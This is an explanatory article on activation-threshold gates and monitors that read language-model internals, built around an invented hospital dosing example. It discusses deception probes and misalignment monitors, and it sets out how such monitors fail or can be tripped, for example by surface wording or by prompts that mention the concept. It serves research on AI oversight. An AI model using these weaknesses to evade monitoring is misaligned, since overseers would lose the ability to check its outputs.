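# Activation-Threshold Gates: Testing Whether an Active Concept Feature Shows Competence

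## What an activation gate is and what a pass is taken to show

An activation gate is a rule that decides whether an AI model's output reaches the user. While the model works on a request, the gate reads some of the numbers the model computes. It releases the output only if certain chosen concepts are active, meaning that their readings reach preset thresholds. If a reading falls short, the user gets no answer or a human takes over. This makes some sense, because if a model gives advice about kidneys while no concept related to kidneys is active inside it, the advice is probably a guess. But the gate also relies on the much stronger claim that a model can do the task if the right concepts are active.

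In an invented example, a hospital runs a language model that drafts dosing advice for its doctors. The right dose depends heavily on kidney clearance, the rate at which a patient's kidneys remove a drug from the blood, and on drug interaction, the way one medicine changes the effect of another. The hospital's engineers find a feature for each concept inside the model and install a gate that lets advice reach the doctor only when both features are active. A doctor asks about an 81-year-old with failing kidneys who already takes a blood thinner. Both features are active and the advice appears on the screen, but so far the doctor knows only that the two features' activations were high.

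### Activations, probes and concept features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026), a system for building monitors from activations, uses Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google with 42 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer.

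A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed sets of weights with one weight for each number in the list. Suppose the hospital's model computes only four numbers per token (all figures here are invented). At the word "clearance" the activation is (2, −1, 3, 0), and the direction for kidney clearance is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 + 0 = 3.6. This sum, the projection of the activation onto the direction, is the reading. If the threshold is 3.0, the concept counts as active at this token. At the next token, "dose", the activation is (1, 4, 1, 2) and the projection is 1.4, so the concept counts as inactive.

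One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, since a probe takes a measurement without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images, and a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The later layers contain no information that the pixels lacked, but they make it easier to read. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. That network had not yet learned to do anything, so a good probe reading does not by itself show ability.

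A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. In slightly simplified notation, they approximate an activation x as

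x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token. The strength comes from the same multiply-and-add as before, plus a constant, with anything below zero set to zero. Training penalises errors in the rewriting and also penalises the total strength, so most features stay at zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in pictures as well as in text.

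A concept feature is a direction or unit whose strength people read as the presence of a named concept. The name is the least reliable part, because a person or another model writes it after looking at passages that activate the SAE's numbered feature. Spanioli and David warn that machine-written descriptions are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. The reconstructions from Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% of the variation, and any concepts it carried, lay outside the dictionary.

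The usual score for a reading is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the readings of the two cases and a tie counts half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Say the hospital's assistant has answered four questions (again with invented figures). The two right answers came with clearance readings of 3.6 and 2.5, the two wrong ones with 3.1 and 1.4. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer reads higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. That sounds useful. But with the threshold at 3.0 the gate releases the answers at 3.6 and 3.1, and one of those is wrong. Half of the released answers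 are right, exactly as many as with no gate at all.

Gao found a gap of this kind in a real monitor that watched for unsafe actions by an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases, so the sample was slightly small. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which two groups it compares. A feature can have an AUROC near 1 for telling passages about kidneys from passages about something else, but that doesn't show whether it can tell right doses from wrong ones.

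### The release rule

For a list R of required concepts, the gate is

release the answer if Aggₜ a(c, t) ≥ τ(c) for every concept c in R

Here a(c, t) is the reading of concept c at token t, τ(c) is the threshold for that concept, and Agg combines the readings at many tokens into one number. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar system. It defines a concept as a name, a way of computing its score from SAE features, and a threshold, then applies logical rules to the active concepts. For instance, if "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active, the system infers the Golden Gate Bridge. *GAVEL* (2026) also composes safety rules from activation concepts. *ActivationReasoning* can set each threshold automatically, at the value that best separates tokens with the concept from tokens without it. This is a sensible way to detect a concept, but it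 doesn't take into account whether the model answered anything correctly.

How a gate aggregates its readings can change its decision. The clearance readings in the tiny invented model were 3.6 and 1.4. Their mean is 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3.0, so a gate that uses the mean withholds the advice, while a gate that uses the maximum releases it. Helff and colleagues take the mean by default. Spanioli and David offer three options, which require the feature to be active at the last token, anywhere, or at least twice. Rounding is a smaller worry. A server may run the same model at a different numerical precision from one day to the next, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that such noise does no harm to probes that read a fixed prompt.

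There is also some reason to doubt that requiring every feature to be active is enough. Spanioli and David turn SAE features into on-off bits and join them with AND, OR and similar operations, using about four features per rule. They compared these rules with a probe that could use all of an SAE's roughly 16,000 features. On 13 tasks where the label depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as spotting spam, the rules did better by 2.57 percentage points on average. On 11 tasks that depend on how sentences or concepts relate, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, they did worse by 5.58 points. Choosing a dose belongs with the second group, because it depends on what the patient's clearance means for one drug when it is taken with another. Requiring both features to be active can show only that both concepts appeared.

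### Gates and alarms

Most activation monitors in use today work the other way round, as alarms that stop an output or call for a closer look when an unwanted concept is active. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score is above a threshold, Google's system can step in instead of continuing the answer. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes probes that check whether Claude's internal states suggest harmful content.

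A reading that is too low is the more serious error for an alarm, but the less serious one for a release gate. An alarm that reads too low lets something harmful through, while one that reads too high blocks a harmless request or wastes some of a reviewer's time. A release gate that reads too low withholds a good answer, which is a nuisance. One that reads too high produces a false pass, which means it releases a wrong answer and gives it a sort of endorsement.

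So a good record for alarms doesn't carry over to gates. An alarm that goes off at every mention of malware is an irritation its builders will try to fix, and Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they chose their thresholds. A dosing gate that opens at every mention of "renal" is dangerous. Long inputs raise another problem. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens. This works well for an alarm, but in a gate it would mean that a single line in a long patient file could open it.

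An activation gate has to handle ordinary text that raises a reading without anyone intending it. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may well be true, but it concerns people trying to keep a reading low.

### An older monitor built on familiar patterns

Engineers were using activations to decide when to trust a network well before language models dominated the field. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) wanted to know when a vision network, such as one in a self-driving car, was working outside its "comfort zone".

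After training, they run the training images through the network again and look at one layer near the output, where each neuron is either on (above zero) or off. For every image the network classifies correctly, they store the layer's pattern under the image's class. They can widen the stored set to include patterns that differ from a stored one in one, two or three neurons. In operation, the monitor compares each new pattern with the set for the class the network has chosen and raises a warning if it finds no match.

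On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the test images. With the set widened by two neurons, the monitor flagged 0.6% of all images, and the network had got 31.66% of those wrong. A warning was therefore useful, but the absence of one was much less so, because the monitor at this setting missed most of the errors. Out of every 10,000 images, the network gets 119 wrong. The monitor flags 60 images, including 19 of the errors, and passes the other 100 errors as familiar. With no widening, it flags 766 images, including 82 of the errors, and still passes 37.

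Cheng and colleagues could rightly promise that a pattern the monitor reports as unseen really is unseen, but they did not and could not promise that a decision with a familiar pattern is correct. Later work on such monitors, including *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), also considers storing each neuron's lowest and highest values instead of on-off patterns, but this doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) explicitly distinguishes rejecting inputs that are unlike the training data from rejecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Even the training data usually contains some inputs that the classifier misclassifies.

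An activation gate checks a few named concepts instead of the whole pattern, which makes it far easier to explain to a doctor. But it relies on much the same inference, that the output is probably good because the inside of the model looks the way it should.

### Three links between a high reading and a right answer

That inference has three links, and each can break while the others hold.

The first is representation, the claim that a high reading means the model represents the concept. Templeton and colleagues call a similar property specificity, and they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activates a feature fits the feature's description. A feature may instead respond to a surface cue, a word or phrase that usually accompanies the concept but can also appear without it. In the hospital, a blank form with the heading "Renal clearance / drug interactions" might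 activate both features before anyone has entered any facts about the patient.

Next, the model has to use the represented concept when it produces the answer. The assistant could represent the patient's poor clearance well and still write down the standard adult dose. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how networks work inside, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to identify parts of a network that might matter, and then intervene on those parts to find out. Templeton and colleagues did intervene on some of their features, and the model's behaviour changed in ways that fitted the descriptions. That result is encouraging, but use has to be shown separately for each feature and task.

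The last link is that answers using the concept are reliably right. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of a feature for deception, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different things. Similarly, a model may lower a dose because clearance is poor, but lower it by half when the right reduction for that drug is a quarter.

Failures at each step of the chain compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clearance feature reflects a real representation in 95% of passes, that the model uses the concept in 80% of those, and that the dose is right in 90% of the remaining passes. The chain then holds in about 68% of passes. The share of released answers that are right could be higher, since a standard dose will sometimes suit the patient by luck, but those extra answers are not right because of the gate.

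### Competence and grounding

"The model understands dosing" is not something that anyone can test, so two narrower terms have to do the work.

Competence is reliable success on a stated task across the variations that matter in use. To test it, a tester must specify the task, what counts as success, which variations matter and how often the model must succeed. For the hospital, the standard might be a dose within 10% of the one a senior pharmacist would choose, in at least 98 of 100 cases (these figures are invented). The model would have to meet this standard at every level of kidney function, with every interacting drug on a list, and however the doctor words the question. A single correct dose is very little evidence of competence. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model does well on holiday photos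 of people holding fish, but shouldn't be expected to do as well on underwater photos, where there are no fingers to rely on.

Grounding is a property of a particular answer. An answer is grounded in a concept if the model represents that concept for the case at hand and the answer depends on it in the way that the concept's role in the task predicts. Grounding therefore covers the links of representation and use, and it can also be tested. If the engineers lower the clearance figure in the patient's notes and change nothing else, the dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys should go down. If they change only the name of the ward, the dose should stay the same. They can also alter the clearance feature itself and see whether the dose changes accordingly.

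An assistant that always lowers the dose for patients with weak kidneys, but always by too little, gives grounded answers and is not competent. Conversely, an assistant that had memorised the hospital's dosing tables might be right nearly every time with neither feature active, and the gate would still block its advice.

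## Stating the competence claim and choosing the concept features

Before looking at any features, the engineers designing a gate define the task and its limits, decide what counts as success, and argue which concepts a competent answer has to use. They then choose how to read those concepts.

The competence claim needs limits. The hospital's assistant drafts dosing advice, but the liver clears many drugs, and for those a pharmacist may rightly ignore the kidneys. A gate that requires an active clearance feature would block good answers about such drugs, or pass them for a reason unrelated to the dose. So the engineers restrict the gate to drugs that leave the body mainly through the kidneys, and send other questions to a pharmacist. They also decide in advance how to grade borderline answers. For example, "reduce the dose and monitor" doesn't count as right, because it doesn't give a dose.

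A concept belongs on the list if changing it alone can change the right dose. If two patients differ only in kidney clearance and a pharmacist would choose different doses for them, any method that gets both doses right must depend on clearance somehow, since nothing else distinguishes the patients. The same argument applies to drug interaction and, for some drugs, to body weight. Neither of the gate's features covers body weight, so the gate checks only part of what a right dose depends on.

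The argument shows that the model needs the information, but not that a clearance feature will be active. An assistant with memorised dosing tables might choose a dose directly from a creatinine result (a blood test doctors use to estimate clearance).

### A monitor for a landing system

The published method most similar to a release gate comes from aviation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a network that locates a runway in a camera image. The European Union's aviation safety agency wants developers to monitor such networks' inputs, outputs and "situation representation", which here means the features a network computes between input and output.

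The network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners from a small image. It cuts the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes 384 activations for each patch. For each corner, a prediction head then assigns weights to the patches and takes the weighted average of their positions. The team limited the head to about 1,500 parameters so that nearly all of the processing would have to happen in the activations they inspect. An error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

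Valentin and colleagues rewrite each patch's activations as a sum of at most eight directions from a dictionary of 512, using an older relative of the SAE called K-SVD. They call the directions atoms, and sort them into contentful atoms, which track the runway itself, and stylistic atoms, which track the look of the picture. They can do this because their dataset shows runway approaches in four renderings, including a flight simulator and Bing's satellite maps. For each atom they work out the share of patches on which it is active in each rendering, and then the coefficient of variation:

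CV = standard deviation of the four shares ÷ mean of the four shares

A hypothetical atom that is active on 4% of patches in every rendering has a CV of 0, while one that is active on 8% of patches in the simulator and never elsewhere has a CV of about 1.7. Atoms below the median CV count as contentful and the others as stylistic, so half of the atoms are contentful whatever the network has learned. Still, the sorting seems meaningful, because the contentful atoms the team inspected respond most strongly to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while the stylistic ones respond to things like rendering artefacts.

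Next the team checks that the prediction head relies on the contentful atoms. They score each atom by multiplying its average strength by the weight the head gives to its direction, and contentful atoms account for 81.7% of the total. This is only partly reassuring, because a second network relies on runway features to about the same degree but is considerably worse at finding runways. The main network started from a pretrained model, while the team trained the second from scratch. The second network's figure is 79.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the main network's, but its average error on test images is 7.45 pixels, compared with 4.39 for the main one.

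The runtime monitor works from the same atoms. For each image it takes a summary of the patches, weighted exactly as the prediction head weights them, and records which atoms are active in that summary. It then computes the probability that the image is within the model's scope:

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …)

Here each a is 1 if the atom is active and 0 if it isn't, each β is that atom's weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The team requires b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive, so the system discards a prediction with no active atoms, and an active atom can only count in the prediction's favour. This is a sensible design for any release gate. A penalty on the weights leaves 34 of the 512 atoms in use, and 78% of those are contentful.

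Valentin and colleagues test the monitor by comparing ordinary crops, which contain the whole runway, with crops from the same images that leave out all four corners. The monitor separates the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.96, but the test is narrow because the network cannot find the corners in any crop of the second group. The test also counts every ordinary crop as acceptable, including the half on which the network's average error is above 1.91 pixels, so the AUROC doesn't measure whether the monitor can tell good estimates from bad ones.

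The team also acknowledges that if all four renderings share a quirk, such as clear skies, an atom that responds to it will pass as contentful. They leave for future work the removal of single atoms, which would test reliance more directly.

The hospital's engineers could borrow from this by writing up the same patients in the house styles of four departments and keeping only features that are active about equally often in each. They could also measure those features where the model uses them to produce the dose, instead of averaging their activation over a long patient file.

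### GAVEL's elements and rules

In the landing monitor, the atoms came first, and people then worked out what they responded to. *GAVEL*, a monitoring system presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts with chosen concepts and then trains a detector to find them. It uses 23 concepts, called cognitive elements. Some are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Others are tasks (creating content), behaviours (threatening, posing as a human) and topics (taxation, payment tools).

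For each element, the developers have GPT-4.1 write about 300 short example texts. They found that activations recorded while the monitored model only reads these texts are weakly related to the element. So they give the model an instruction of the form "Think about making threats while revising the following", add the example text, and record activations while the model writes its revision, which improves detection substantially. They record the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, across several neighbouring layers. Detectors that use attention output caught 95.5% of positive cases on average, against 82.3% for detectors that use the output of the layers' other main component.

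The detector is a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries information forward. It processes five tokens at a time and gives each element a probability at each token, so several elements can be active at once. Boolean rules then combine the elements. The rule for a fake tax authority is "threaten AND taxation". The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content AND at least one of three other elements, such as a directive to click on something. An element counts as present if it has appeared at any token in a window, which in the developers' tests is usually the whole conversation. When a rule is satisfied, the system can stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations.

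The developers tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with nine kinds of misuse and 500 harmless but closely related conversations for each. The AUROC was 0.98 or higher for every kind, and GAVEL raised false alarms on at most 2% of the related conversations. The small concepts partly explain these results. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. GAVEL's results also held up in Spanish and Mandarin, although the example texts were in English. On everyday conversations, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% in one collection and 8.8% in another, and the higher rate would be a nuisance in practice.

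GAVEL evidently works as an alarm, but what its detector measures is less clear. When the model produces the training activations for threats, its prompt contains the word "threats" and a threatening text, which the model is rewriting. The detector could have learned to respond to the word, the text or the act of rewriting. It can't depend on the instruction alone, because the test conversations don't contain one. A dosing gate, however, would receive such instructions all the time. A doctor who ends a question with "please think about kidney clearance" recreates the conditions under which the developers collect their positive examples. The gate may then open whether or not clearance affects the dose.

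The long window is also wrong for a gate. The clearance feature might become active while the doctor asks about one patient, and the drug interaction feature ten messages later, in a question about another. The gate would count both as present and release the advice.

### Single features, probes and combinations

Helff and colleagues compare three ways to build a concept from SAE features, all starting from tokens labeled for the concept. The simplest uses the one feature whose average strength differs most between tokens with and without the concept. The next uses a weighted sum of several such features. The most elaborate uses a shallow decision tree, which can require one feature to be active and another to be inactive, so that a slur counts towards "hate" unless the text is educational.

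They tested all three on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of unsafe text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases.

| Reading | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain SAE features, without the system | 57.9% |
| One feature per concept | 73.4% |
| Weighted sum of features | 79.2% |
| Decision tree over features | 83.0% |

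Combining features helps, and helps more when the wording is indirect. When Helff and colleagues replaced colour words with phrases like "coloured like a tomato", the plain SAE features identified none of the colours, while the weighted sums recovered most of them. But a combination can't make up for features that the SAE lacks. On misinformation about ethics, law and safety, plain features were close to guessing and even the decision tree reached only 62%.

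Each concept in this system also has a soft threshold, meaning that the system keeps the amount by which the reading a exceeds the threshold τ, max(a − τ, 0). A clearance reading of 3.6 with a threshold of 3.0 would give 0.6. But the system converts the readings to yes or no before it applies its logical rules, so a reading that barely passes counts as much as a very strong one.

A gate that uses a single feature is the easiest to explain to a doctor, but the feature may often be inactive when it should be active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts with the same meaning as the texts that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them too. Many features with a clear meaning did poorly on this test, and the average result got worse as the dictionaries got larger. A gate that uses such a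 feature withholds good answers, which tempts its owners to lower the threshold.

The main alternative is a supervised probe, which can use all of the activations at once. Probes are hard to beat for plain detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAEs sometimes perform best on a particular dataset, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brings no consistent gain. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is more favorable to SAEs. Its experiments on prompts about bioweapons suggest that classifiers built on features can compete with probes on raw activations, but add significant complexity.

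Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, also got fairly good results from SAEs in a version of GPT-4o. Probes that used each feature's highest reading in a passage generally beat probes on the raw activations at the last token. But in two of four tests on a new kind of text, the SAE probes generalized less well. The method that needed the fewest labelled examples was to add a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the activations that follow. This method suits a gate poorly, because a gate is supposed to measure what the model computes while it answers the doctor, and a question about clearance might well activate the concept by itself.

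The researcher Sam Marks disputed that these comparisons count against SAEs, arguing in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not have done better. Marks sees the experiments as a test of whether a classifier handles new data better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. A concept gate relies on almost exactly that improvement, so the negative result matters here on either interpretation. Marks would prefer a test in which people use their own understanding to include or exclude particular features, as the hospital's engineers do. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs lose by a clear margin on a task people care about, they have probably failed to find the right concepts.

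A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples it is trained on, so small choices about those examples can decide what it detects. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, layers, facts and tokens. They had the model process each factual statement twice, once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

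A standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best prompts for each dataset gave 0.797, though the team used the test results to pick them. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained with prompts about pressure scored 0.697. All of these are called "deception probes", so a buyer could not tell from the name alone which kind of deception each one catches.

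If the hospital trains a clearance probe on kidney notes and football reports, it will get a detector of medical text. The engineers need pairs of notes that mention clearance equally often, where only one note describes a patient with poor clearance.

Single features detect broad disease categories fairly well in real clinical text. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar et al., 2026) looked for 17 such categories, including circulatory and respiratory disease, in 11 open models, using 8,617 hospital discharge summaries labelled by professional coders. The best single SAE feature for each category had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A full probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in all but one of the models. Much finer concepts, such as "this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly", may be harder to find.

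A small combination of features per concept looks like the best choice for the hospital, with a probe for comparison. If the probe detects the concept much better than the features do, the engineers have chosen the wrong features. If even the probe can't detect it, they should probably not build the gate.

### Topic, instance and operation

Even a feature that reads well may have a misleading label. "Kidney clearance" could refer to a topic that the text mentions, to an instance of the concept that is present in the case, or to an operation that the model is carrying out. For the dosing assistant the difference looks like this (the examples are invented):

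| What the feature tracks | Where it would be active |
|---|---|
| Topic | "The clinic has updated its leaflet on kidney clearance." |
| Instance | "This patient's clearance is 25 ml a minute." |
| Operation | The model is working out a lower dose because the clearance is 25 |

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on both code with security flaws and abstract discussion of security flaws. They see this as a sign that the model has a general concept, and they may well be right, but it is a serious problem for a gate. Suppose a company released an AI-written code review only if this feature was active, assuming that the model must then have noticed the flaw. A review that missed the flaw and only discussed security in general could pass just as easily.

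Another of their features comes closer to tracking instances. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, so they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, where it was also active, and a misspelling in ordinary English, where it was not. It was also active on division by zero. They concluded that it represents errors in code generally. A label needs this kind of testing against alternative explanations before anyone relies on it.

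Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for something like an operation, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is also active on functions that do no arithmetic themselves but call a function that adds, and it is not active on those that call a function that multiplies. When they forced the feature to be active while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. This feature is about as close as a published one comes to what a gate needs, but its activity indicates only that the model is treating the code as addition, and the model could still get the sum wrong.

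Vaidyanathan and colleagues' disease features seem to track more than the topic. The team took the ten best features for each category and counted how many were active on different texts. By design, all ten were active on full notes from the category. Only 2.0 to 2.7 were active on a bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction", in the Qwen models. Part of that drop may come from the diagnosis being so short, but length can't explain why the count was only 0.3 to 0.6 on full-length notes from a neighbouring category.

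Having chosen to track an instance, the engineers must also decide what the hospital's feature should mean. If it means "this patient's clearance is poor", the gate will block correct advice for everyone with healthy kidneys. If it means "this patient's clearance, whatever it is", the gate can pass an answer that treats failing kidneys as healthy. The engineers choose the first meaning and narrow the task again. The gate will handle only patients whose laboratory results already show poor clearance and who take at least one medicine known to interact with the new drug. Both concepts are always relevant for these patients, and a wrong dose is most dangerous for them.

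### The claim for the dosing assistant

The engineers can now write the claim down. All of its figures are invented:

> The patient is an adult whose kidney clearance is below 60 ml a minute and who takes at least one medicine on the hospital's interaction list. The doctor asks the assistant for a dose of one of 40 listed drugs, all of which leave the body mainly through the kidneys. If the features for "this patient's clearance is poor" and "this patient's medicines interact" are both above their thresholds while the assistant writes the dose, then in at least 98 of 100 cases the dose is within 10% of the one a senior pharmacist would choose. This holds at every clearance below 60, for every listed drug and medicine, and however the doctor words the question.

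The condition "while the assistant writes the dose" is needed because the patient's file will nearly always contain the words "clearance" and "interaction". Feature activations measured while the assistant reads the file would therefore be high for almost every patient, even when the assistant then ignores both problems.

As it stands, the claim could be true of an assistant that is right 98% of the time with or without the gate. So the engineers add that the answers the gate releases must be right more often than the answers it withholds. They also write down that they expect this because the released doses should be grounded in both concepts, even when the notes describe the patient's condition in unusual words. They fix the list of drugs, the pharmacist's standard and the features before seeing any test results, so that nobody can later drop a difficult drug to make the claim hold.

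## Setting the threshold and working out what a pass is worth

The engineers have written down what should be true when both features are above their thresholds, but they haven't set the thresholds yet. For that they need cases with known answers. They take 10,000 past questions that fit the claim, let the assistant draft a dose for each, and ask senior pharmacists to mark the doses. The pharmacists mark 8,000 as right and 2,000 as wrong. The engineers then work out which answers the gate would have released at different thresholds, moving both thresholds together to keep things simple (all the hospital's figures are invented):

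| Both thresholds | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share released | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2.0 | 7,920 | 1,700 | 96.2% | 82.3% |
| 3.0 | 7,600 | 1,200 | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 4.0 | 6,400 | 700 | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| 5.0 | 4,000 | 300 | 43.0% | 93.0% |
| 6.0 | 1,600 | 100 | 17.0% | 94.1% |

At a threshold of 3.0, the gate passes 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It releases 8,800 answers, of which 86.4% are right, compared with 80% without the gate. It also blocks 400 right answers and still lets 1,200 wrong ones reach the doctors. A stricter threshold would let fewer wrong answers through but block more right ones.

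### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern networks. They describe a system with two numbers:

coverage = P(released)

selective risk = P(wrong | released)

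A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The hospital's curve starts at a risk of 20% with full coverage, falls to 13.6% at 88% coverage, and then flattens. Even when the gate releases only 17% of answers, 5.9% of those are wrong, which is above the 2% limit in the engineers' claim. None of these thresholds makes the claim true, and the flattening suggests that a stricter one wouldn't either, so the engineers need better features.

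Curves for real language models vary a lot with the confidence score and the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on a set of science questions. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions using a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words, but 46.3% using a score based on checking its own answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same check only cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also compares methods at matched coverage, which makes the comparison fair because a gate can look more accurate than another just by answering fewer questions.

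Which point on the curve to choose depends on how bad a false pass is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a measure that amounts to

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − q)

where q is the accuracy that released answers must exceed to be worth having. This is the same as counting each right answer released as a gain of 1 − q and each wrong one as a loss of q. If q is 0.8, a false pass costs four times what a right answer gains, and the best threshold in the hospital's table is 4.0. If q is 0.9, a false pass costs nine times as much, and the best threshold is 5.0. If q is 0.98, which is the hospital's own standard, the utility is negative at every threshold and the hospital should release nothing.

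The error weights used for an alarm would be wrong for this gate. Kramár and colleagues weighted the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. A hospital that weighted the rate of blocked good answers ten times as heavily as the rate of false passes would choose a gate that is much too loose.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

The 10,000 marked cases have to be held out, meaning that the engineers didn't use them to find the features. Otherwise the features will look better on these cases than on new ones. Picking the threshold that did best on the marked cases creates the same problem, because part of its success is luck. The engineers therefore need another set of cases to measure the released accuracy they report.

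*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares several ways of picking a threshold. One is to accept the more confident half of the cases, regardless of the error rate. Another is to take the loosest threshold at which the error rate on the held-out cases meets the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show how a rule much like the second can fail in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*.

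Each released answer adds 1 − α to a total if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right, where α is the error rate the target allows. The released answers meet the target if the total is zero or less. For the hospital, α is 0.02, so it takes 49 right answers to make up for one wrong one.

As the threshold loosens, this total rises and falls, and can dip below zero by chance. Choosing the loosest passing threshold tends to select such dips. Wang and colleagues construct an exact example in which the chosen threshold misses the target on new cases, even though they come from the same source as the held-out ones. They propose starting from a safe threshold with some margin, confirmed on separate data, and loosening it by only a limited number of cases. On three question-answering datasets, this released more answers than the safe threshold alone, but the method was very conservative where the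 margin was small.

Geifman and El-Yaniv handle luck differently. They sort the held-out cases by confidence and try the middle one as the threshold. If m cases pass and e of them are wrong, they solve this equation for b:

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summing over j = 0, 1, …, e

The left side is the chance of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. With a small δ, b is a cautious upper limit on the error rate. They loosen the threshold if b is below the target and tighten it otherwise, halving the search range each time. Each attempt is another chance for b to fall below the true error rate by luck, so they divide δ by the number of attempts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network got about 6.5% of images wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

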